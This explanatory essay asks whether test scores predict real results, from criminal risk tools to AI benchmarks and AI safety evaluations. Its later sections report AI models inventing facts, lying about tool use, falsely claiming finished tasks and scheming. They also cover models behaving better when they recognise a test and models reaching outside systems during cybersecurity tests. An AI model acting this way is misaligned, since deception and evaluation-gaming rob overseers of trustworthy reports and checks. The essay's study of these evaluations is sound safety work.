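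Detention is at the other extreme. Across tools for predicting violence, 41 percent of people labelled high-risk went on to offend violently, according to Palo Alto University. If a court detained everyone with that label, most of them would be people who would not have offended violently. Narayanan, who also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, says that detaining people for predicted crimes may be unjust even without any racial disparity, because it fails to respect them as responsible agents.

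The same tools are easier to defend as a reason for leniency. About 91 percent of people labelled low-risk did not offend violently, though this is partly because few people do. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built one of the first parole scores in the 1920s to make the parole system more liberal. Of the 68 men with the most favourable records, only one offended again.

An appeal protects people when the data are wrong. In the 2010s the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not correct, and some families ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Wang and colleagues argue that proper appeals would cancel the savings that make such systems attractive. Whether they would depends on the cost of each appeal. If all 800 of the employer's rejected applicants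 appealed at $500 each, the total would be $400,000, about a quarter of the test's yearly gain.

But an appeal can't correct a weak prediction made from accurate data, because a rejected applicant can't prove that they would have done well. Only further evidence can help, such as a second assessment or a trial period. A reversible action leaves the employer time to collect that evidence.

Acting on a weak score is easiest to defend when the person it flags also stands to benefit. A worker whom the safety questionnaire flags by mistake loses some time on the course but may learn something useful. If the employer dismissed flagged workers instead, the same worker would lose a job over an accident that would never have happened.

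## Do AI capability scores predict results in real use?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Businesses use benchmark scores to choose between models much as the employer uses its numerical test to choose between applicants. Here the cases are models, and the criterion is whatever result the user wants, such as working software or correctly processed invoices.

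Benchmark scores often correlate strongly with each other. This means the benchmarks rank models similarly, which is useful if one is cheaper to run, but they could all still fail to predict how well the models do real work. Researchers seldom measure how benchmark scores correlate with results outside testing.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53 percent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, even counting fairly weak evidence such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About 35 percent compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 31 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or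 statistical tests to compare results. A comparison with a more realistic setting need not include a correlation, so probably far fewer than a third of these benchmarks had anything like a validity coefficient.

### What commonsense benchmarks predict

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four popular common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that need common sense. In these benchmarks, a model has to choose, for example, the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene or the right way to use a household object. The paper also tested a reworked version of each benchmark, with questions removed or rephrased to fix known flaws.

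The researchers tested 23 models from six families (groups of related models from the same developer). The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. Eight further tasks served as criteria. False Beliefs requires the model to track what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP requires it to follow physical changes through a series of events. Others test whether it understands sarcasm, indirect requests and what a speaker implies without saying.

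The four original benchmarks correlated with each other at about .92 on average, but their correlations with the eight tasks were much less consistent. One benchmark correlated at .88 with the False Beliefs task, and most of the significant positive correlations were with that task or TRIP. For implied meanings, several correlations were significantly negative by one measure, meaning that models with more "common sense" tended to do worse.

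Even the good correlations might exist only because some models are better at everything. To test this, the researchers controlled for model size, family and performance on three unrelated benchmarks (grammar, mathematics and logic, and advanced science). No correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. But 23 models are very few for so many controls, and some of the estimates were still large, so the benchmarks may still have incremental validity.

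A second analysis was more favourable. The researchers fitted a prediction formula to five families and used it on the sixth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. For accuracy on False Beliefs, a formula with only size and the unrelated benchmarks predicted worse than guessing the average. Adding the commonsense scores raised the share of variance explained to 48 percent for False Beliefs and from 4 to 45 percent for TRIP. But for sarcasm and recognising how a speaker feels, every formula did worse than guessing the average.

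The benchmarks were a poor guide to which model to pick. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task shared only about one model. A model's rank differed between benchmark and task by about six places out of 23, compared with between seven and eight if the models were ordered at random. Reworking the benchmarks didn't help. Three of the four reworked versions ranked models much as the originals did, and the fourth correlated at only .35 with False Beliefs, while its original correlated at .88.

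These results are about common sense in older, openly available models, and the eight tasks are themselves tests. One has only 31 questions, so its results are too noisy for any benchmark to predict well. Gevers and Daelemans show that a benchmark's name is a bad guide to what its scores predict, but their study does not establish how well the scores predict useful work.

### Size, release date and the leading few

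Larger AI models do better on nearly every benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that when the methods psychologists use to find separate abilities behind human test scores are applied to these benchmarks, they tend to pick up model size instead. A rival approach from computer science uses the regular relationship between size and performance but ignores measurement error. Kearns combined the two in a statistical model where size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores that also contain error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than the computer-science approach did. That makes it a better summary of an AI model's abilities, but it was still tested against other benchmarks rather than results in real use.

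Release date causes a similar problem, because newer models have higher scores and are also more useful. If scores and usefulness each correlate at .90 with release date, they will correlate at .90 × .90 = .81 with each other even if they are unrelated among models released in the same month. In that case, a buyer could do as well by choosing the newest model without looking at the scores.

If r is the correlation across all models, and a and b are the correlations of score and usefulness with release date, the correlation among models of the same date is

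(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)).

With a and b at .90, an impressive r of .90 falls to .47.

Most buyers consider only a few leading models, which brings back range restriction. If r is .90 across all models, and the leaders' scores are spread only a fifth as widely, r among the leaders is about .38. The correlation falls because the leaders' scores are so close together that other factors account for a larger share of the differences in usefulness, even though the formula for predicting usefulness from the score is the same.

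The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the leaders are often nearly tied. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software part. If the software benchmarks predict programming work, someone who used the overall index to choose a model for programming would pick the wrong one.

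Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the index too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work, against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of them met that standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. That 17-point gap matters a great deal to anyone who has to correct the output. We can't estimate r from one pair of models, though, because even an index that predicts very well overall will give similar scores to some models that differ in real work.

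### Scores against results

Few studies allow a validity coefficient to be calculated. In one that does, the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects with ongoing campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. They then compared each model's ranking with the amounts raised. The best model put 79 percent of pairs in the right order.

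They then checked whether three well-known benchmarks predicted which of 19 models would forecast best. Their results are below, converted to correlations and with the usual intervals added.

| Benchmark | What it tests | r | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | .20 | −.28 to .60 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | .30 | −.17 to .67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level reasoning | .57 | .15 to .81 |

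These coefficients resemble those of hiring tests, and they are also measured against a noisy criterion. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the contest with 26 new projects, the models' performance in the two contests correlated at only about .54, similar to the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers. Correcting for this noise would raise the three coefficients to about .27, .41 and .77. The intervals are too wide to rank the benchmarks reliably. Anthropic's models were among the leaders on most common benchmarks but finished near the bottom of the AI models in the first contest.

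The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from public software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 AI solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human solutions that the projects had once accepted, and rejected about a third of them. After adjusting for that rejection rate, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

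A model that solves 60 percent of the benchmark would therefore get far fewer than 60 percent of its solutions accepted on the first attempt. METR stresses that the AI models couldn't revise their work after a review, as human programmers usually can. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

Despite this gap, the benchmark could still help a buyer choose a model, because the ranking would stay the same if maintainers rejected half of every model's passing solutions. But METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, although it passed about as many tests as some of them, and a buyer who saw only the scores would miss that difference.

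In June 2026 a US government directive accidentally created an experiment by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which had solved 69 percent of a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80 percent for Fable 5. The benchmark has 731 tasks, so chance is very unlikely to explain an 11-point lead, though it could easily explain a 3-point one.

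Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study measured the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the program within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Among 1,208 developers who upgraded to newer models on five other occasions, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

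The study's design is good, but its criterion, the share of changes merged, is weak. Developers already merged 94.5 percent of their changes before the upgrades, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who wrote the change also merged it 95 percent of the time, so a merge mainly shows that developers were satisfied with their own work. The number of merged changes per week has no such ceiling, and it rose by 2.4 percent after upgrades, with an interval from −4.9 to 10.2 percent. The study therefore can't rule out a gain of 5 or even 10 percent, which would be valuable to any software firm.

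Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI models tasks that the older model could already do. That would resemble the job that needs only moderate numerical skill, where very high marks on the employer's test add nothing. If so, a benchmark could accurately predict which model solves harder problems and still not predict how much work gets done, until developers start assigning harder problems.

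Comparing the results of people who use different models would be misleading, because people choose their models. In one week of data, the merge rate for changes made with the lower-scoring Opus 4.8 was 2.6 percentage points higher than for those made with Fable 5. When Hua compared changes by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 percentage points and was no longer significant.

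AI models have beaten experts on written biology tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments, which raises the worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies of this were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

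The scores measured what the models knew, but success in the trial also depended on whether beginners asked the right questions and could carry out the answers by hand. The trial compared people with and without AI, so it didn't measure the correlation between scores and success. Its non-significant result doesn't rule out a real benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show how much today's much stronger models would help.

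### Choosing between two models

Suppose the employer is choosing between two leading AI models, at the same price, to process its invoices. Among leading models, the share of invoices handled correctly has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each point is worth $5,000 a year. The benchmark score correlates with that share at r = .40.

If the two models are chosen at random from the leading models, the one with the higher score is better 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The higher of two scores averages .56 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the model with that score gains .40 × .56 × $50,000, or about $11,300 a year. A perfectly predictive score would gain about $28,200, so using the benchmark, which is free to look up, achieves 40 percent of the possible gain.

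The employer can do better than this average, because it knows how far apart the two scores are. In the normal model, the chance that the higher scorer is the better model is

Φ(r × gap / √(2 × (1 − r²))),

where the gap is in standard deviations of the leading models' scores.

The employer could also try both models on 50 of its own invoices and have somebody check the results, which would cost $5,000 at $100 per invoice. The last column of the table shows how much the trial would improve the expected result over choosing by score alone, before subtracting that cost and assuming that each model handles about 70 percent of the invoices correctly.

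| Gap in scores | Chance that the higher scorer is better | Yearly gain over a coin toss | Yearly value of a 50-invoice trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | $1,000 | $20,100 |
| 0.5 | 56% | $5,000 | $16,500 |
| 1 | 62% | $10,000 | $12,600 |
| 2 | 73% | $20,000 | $6,900 |
| 5 | 94% | $50,000 | $600 |

The trial is worth its cost if the gap between the two models' scores is below about 2.5 standard deviations, as it will be for most pairs of leading models. When the scores are nearly tied, they are almost no help in choosing a model, and the trial is worth four times what it costs. In this example, about one in five tied pairs would differ in real use by 17 points or more, the gap that Hong found. A 17-point difference would be worth $85,000 a year to the employer.

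Fifty invoices are too few to show which model is better, because chance alone could easily put the worse one ahead by several points. The employer should give the trial about two thirds of the weight and the benchmark one third. If the benchmark predicts a 4-point lead for one model and the trial shows a 1-point lead for the other, the first is still very slightly the better choice.

The value of a trial also depends on how long the employer will keep the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and version 5.2 by November. If the employer switches models every three months, a trial between two nearly tied models is worth only about $5,000, which barely covers its cost. A firm with ten times as many invoices would gain ten times as much from the same trial, so large users have much more reason to run their own tests.

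A careless trial can also mislead. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model from an earlier generation the same data-analysis task 20 times. Three of the programs it wrote didn't run and five others produced extreme errors, but eight did about as well as middling entries by human experts. Someone who tried the task once could have concluded that the model was competent or hopeless, depending on luck, so a trial needs to include many tasks and repeat some of them.

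The person who checks the results also has to examine more than how they look. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests whether a client would accept an AI model's work. Asked to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

### What current scores are good enough for

Scores are most useful for ruling out much weaker models. In the earlier example, the leaders' scores are spread a fifth as widely as those of all models, so a gap of five standard deviations among the leaders is one standard deviation among all models. The table shows that with a gap that large, the higher scorer would be better 94 percent of the time, so a trial would waste money. An employer can use benchmarks to cut a list of 50 models to three or four and then test those on its own work, just as it used the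 safety questionnaire to decide whom to send to the assessor.

If a small, cheap model already handles nearly all of the employer's invoices correctly, however, a more capable one can add little. The employer would be wrong to rule out the small model because of its scores, and could find this out by running a trial.

Scores can also show the general direction of progress, because differences between generations of models are large. It is less clear how fast real usefulness is rising. METR estimated that the share of solutions that maintainers would accept rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Among only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4 points, with an even wider margin. Forecasters have little evidence that a ten-point gain on a benchmark will mean a ten-point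 gain in finished work.

On present evidence, a narrow lead on a benchmark is a poor reason to pay more for a model. If the employer's two models score half a standard deviation apart, choosing the higher scorer is worth $10,000 a year on average. The employer should not pay $20,000 more for that model without trying both, though a trial may well show that the difference is worth much more than $10,000.

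Average scores are even worse at predicting rare, expensive mistakes. Most benchmarks mark an answer as right or wrong, so a small slip and a disaster lower the score equally. In Perrett and colleagues' repeated task, two of the programs ran without an error message but gave estimates that were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. An employer could easily spot an error that absurd, but might miss a payment to the wrong supplier because it looks like any other payment.

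## Do safety evaluations predict how a model behaves after release?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something undesired, such as reporting that it checked an invoice when it had not. The criterion, meaning the outcome the evaluation is supposed to predict, is how often the model does the same thing after release.

Most safety benchmarks fall well short of that criterion. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and 81 percent covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance. A failure rate in a test also differs from a failure rate in use, because users may seldom make the requests that the test contains. If a model fails on 2 percent of harmful requests, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, it will fail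 in 2 of every 100,000 conversations. If one conversation in 100 contains such a request, it will fail in 20 of every 100,000. Yu and colleagues calculate that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk after accounting for real-world frequencies.

Many benchmarks just ask a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) doubt that the answers resemble what the same model does as an agent, when it reads real files and messages and uses software tools. They compare such benchmarks to a questionnaire about extraversion, which is valid only if high scorers behave like extraverts. They concede that nobody yet knows how well a model's answers match its actions.

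### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast directly how a model would behave after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another AI model then checked each replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies that contained each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was in use, the researchers checked its real replies in the same way.

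The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These final forecasts came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the team couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results.

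OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. On this scale, forecasting 10 cases when there are 20 is as large an error as forecasting 100 when there are 200. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of adversarial prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the adversarial prompts in 7. Tossing a coin would get 12 or more right less than once in 500 attempts. Three of the six errors with the adversarial prompts concerned extremism,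 where the measured failure rate was zero for every model and so showed no change.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, so the forecasts also need to be checked starting from the predicted changes. By the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. The rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of these, and in 7 it moved by at least that much. In the 14 cases where the actual change was smaller than 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the adversarial prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

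### A high correlation and a poor forecast of change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but it was slightly worse on average. The test of whether it was better gave a p-value of .66, so it provided no support for the simulation. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

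| Misbehaviour | Old model | Forecast for new model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its old level, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

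The correlation can be .91 despite such errors because it is calculated across both common and rare misbehaviours. GPT-5.4 invented facts almost 150 times as often as it showed signs of evaluation awareness, the rarest of the 20 categories. Any forecast that puts the common misbehaviours above the rare ones will have a high correlation with the outcomes. Similarly, forecasting the temperature in 20 cities by repeating the previous year's figures would produce a very high correlation, because Cairo is always warmer than Oslo, but it would not show which cities are getting warmer.

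To see how much correlation comes for free, let L be the standard deviation of the old rates across misbehaviours and C the standard deviation of the changes, both on the logarithmic scale. If the changes are unrelated to the old rates, then a forecast of no change has a correlation with the outcomes of

r = L / √(L² + C²).

For the 20 misbehaviours, L is about 1.49 and C about .77 in natural logarithms, which gives a predicted correlation of .89. The actual correlation between the old rates and GPT-5.4's rates is .87. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 do hardly better, correlating with the same outcomes at .88.

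When a developer decides whether to replace one model with another, it mainly needs to know what will get worse. The correlation between the forecast changes and the actual changes is only about .39, and with 20 misbehaviours the 95 percent interval runs from −.06 to .71. Even .39 may be too high, because both changes are measured from the same estimate of the old model's rate, and any error in that estimate moves them in the same direction. Excluding calculator hacking, however, raises the correlation to about .73.

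The forecasts still have some incremental validity. The formula for two predictors gives a correlation of about .89 for the old rates and the forecasts together, compared with .87 for the old rates alone. A developer should probably start from the old rate and adjust it only part of the way towards the forecast.

A forecast that a new model will behave like the old one also can't reveal a misbehaviour the old one never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated replies would have discovered it before release. This is only one success, and the researchers already knew what had happened. But adversarial prompts written for known problems might well have missed it.

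The simulation may also improve. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own release, the simulated rates still differed from the real rates, so most of the large errors must come from an unrealistic simulation rather than from changes in what users ask. Without those errors, the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. But some variation may be unpredictable, since a single model's rates often changed more from week to week than from one model to the next.

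### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and the paper compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in private data.

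The correlation was .65 and the average error about threefold, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But this correlation also pools common and rare misbehaviours. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, once by their real rates and once by their rates on WildChat. The two rankings had an average correlation of .57 across 18 categories. Five models are too few to give a reliable ranking in any one category, but an average this high over 18 categories is very unlikely to be due to chance.

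This within-category correlation is much better evidence than the pooled one for choosing between models. It is high only if the test shows which model lies more, and the fact that lying is more common than extremism does not raise it. Williams and colleagues report that, for three of the models, WildChat correctly predicted which of two would do better about 64 percent of the time. In the normal model, a score with r = .42 is equally accurate, so WildChat is about as useful for choosing between two models as a structured interview is for choosing between two applicants.

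The method worked much less well for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses probably explain most of that gap, because 95 percent of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11. But most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so they provide few opportunities for such behaviour and would be little help to an employer that wants an agent to pay its invoices.

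Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several developers by how often they misbehaved on WildChat. For 11 models, this ranking correlated at .97 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations that test for serious misalignment. Models' behavior in ordinary conversations may indicate how they would behave when the stakes are high, or ordinary failures, such as invented facts, may also determine most of the Petri score. The researchers don't know which explanation is correct.

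### Early warnings that came too late

Some dangerous behaviour is too rare, or too difficult for current models, to test directly, so evaluators use precursor evaluations, which test for simpler abilities that should appear first. In May 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research built precursor evaluations for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. These evaluations tested whether models could reason about themselves and about what other people know. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself.

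Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compared the results of precursor and scheming tests for 22 models. Both sets of tests had easy, medium and hard versions, and each model took every test 100 times. At each level of difficulty, the evaluators tried ten cut scores for the precursors against ten for scheming. A model that scored below the precursor cut but above the scheming cut was a miss, and a useful warning would have a pair of cut scores that produced no misses.

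Apollo Research found some pairs of cut scores that produced few misses, but often only because the cut score for scheming was so high that hardly any model could exceed it. Many of the more useful pairs had misses. The precursor scores also explained little of the variance in scheming scores. Apollo judged their predictive power low to medium, and clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

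Low explained variance alone would not justify that verdict, as the employer's hiring test shows. The misses are more serious, because a developer that relies on a precursor may not test for scheming until the precursor appears. A false alarm would only lead it to run those tests sooner than necessary.

The easy versions of the precursor tasks predicted somewhat better than the hard ones, which were useless or misleading. Solving a hard version usually required one unexpected insight, and even very capable models often missed it and scored zero, so a zero did not show that a model lacked the general ability. An early warning also has to be easier than the behaviour it precedes, which was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones.

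The scheming tests may partly explain the poor prediction. General capability correlated with the precursor scores at .82 but with the scheming scores at only .41, perhaps because scheming depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. If general capability were the only link between the two sets of scores, they would correlate at .82 × .41, or about .34. Because the scheming scores also came from tests, the study can't show how well precursor scores predict behaviour after release. Apollo Research recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

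### When a model recognises the test

A safety evaluation can become less valid when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better as a result, its score will make it look safer than it is.

Like uneven coaching, uneven awareness can also change which model scores best. Suppose that two models never misbehave in tests they recognise. The measured rate is then

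m × (1 − q),

where m is the true rate of misbehaviour and q is the share of tests the model recognises. A model with a true rate of 1 percent that recognises 10 percent of tests will have a measured rate of 0.90 percent. One with a true rate of 1.5 percent that recognises half of them will have a measured rate of 0.75 percent, so the worse model gets the better score.

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled 99 to 100 percent of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a question looked like an exam. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its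 reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 27 percent of tests for scheming.

Newer models mention being tested more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo Research had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

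Signs of evaluation awareness have continued to increase in newer models. OpenAI reported more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its summary in thezvi's November 2026 commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic reported a significant increase for Claude Sonnet 5. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added that models don't always put this awareness into words, so counts based on their written reasoning are probably too low.

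Testing models on replayed real work makes them less likely to recognise a test, but they sometimes still do. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, with another AI model imitating the software tools. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53 percent. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be between about 30 and 69 percent. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was 57 percent, so open recognition does not explain the improvement, although recognition that the models didn't mention still could.

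Researchers have to alter a model's awareness of being tested to learn whether that awareness changes its behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising fake situations. The model mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its better scores. The model dates from September 2025, and that part could be larger or smaller for current models.

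A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better. It may act carelessly if it thinks nothing is real, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a request when they believe it tests their capabilities. The paper concludes that the total rate of awareness is a poor guide to behaviour, because different beliefs about a test have different effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, similarly warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

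### A release decision

Suppose a developer will release a new model only if the rate at which it falsely claims to have finished a task is below some limit. A simulation that starts from public conversations forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 replies. If 95 percent of such forecasts are within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, the actual rate is probably between about 0.9 and 110 per 100,000.

The forecast is enough to make the decision if the limit is outside that range. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

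| Release limit per 100,000 | Chance that the actual rate is above it | Does the forecast settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | Yes, hold the model back |
| 2 | 91% | No |
| 10 | 50% | No |
| 20 | 29% | No |
| 50 | 9% | No |
| 200 | 0.7% | Yes, release it |

A developer may not need 95 percent certainty, however. If releasing a model that exceeds the limit is nine times as bad as needlessly delaying one that doesn't, the action threshold for a delay is a 10 percent chance that the model exceeds the limit. The developer should then release the model if the limit is 50 and delay it if the limit is 20, even though the range includes both limits.

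Simulating more conversations would hardly reduce the error. In a sample of 100,000 replies, a rate of 10 per 100,000 would usually produce between 5 and 18 cases by chance, so most of the elevenfold error has other causes. Better source material reduces it more. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors are 1.86 times smaller with OpenAI's own data, which narrows the range to about 1.7 to 59, entirely below a limit of 100.

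The developer could also release the model to a small group first. In 200,000 real replies, it should find about 20 cases if the rate is 10 per 100,000 and about 40 if the rate is 20 per 100,000, a difference large enough that the two rates would seldom be confused by chance. This approach is sensible if the harm is a few dozen people receiving a false report that they can correct.

### Failures too rare to count

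The case for relying on scores is weakest for rare, severe failures, because no developer can use a trial release to count disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the coding simulation, neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, but zero cases in 54,218 tasks are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 18,000.

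The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations in 3 of 141,006 runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. At that rate, about four in five sets of 10,000 runs would contain no such incident. The incidents also depended on a mistake that nobody had planned to test. The models had internet access, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

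Severe failures may also differ in kind from the common ones researchers can count. A score that accurately predicts how often a model invents facts could fail completely to predict sabotage by a model that deliberately hides it, because such a model has a reason to behave well in tests. Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, which doesn't work if the model leaves the deception out of that reasoning.

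The best counterargument is that evaluators can deliberately sample rare situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is of a dangerous type, and a model fails in one in 1,000 of those. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly contain no failures, but 10,000 conversations of the dangerous type should contain about ten. Evaluators can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the failure rate in the dangerous conversations by their share of all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future simulations. It works only if evaluators know which conversations are dangerous, and a new model with new tools may create dangers that don't appear in earlier conversations.

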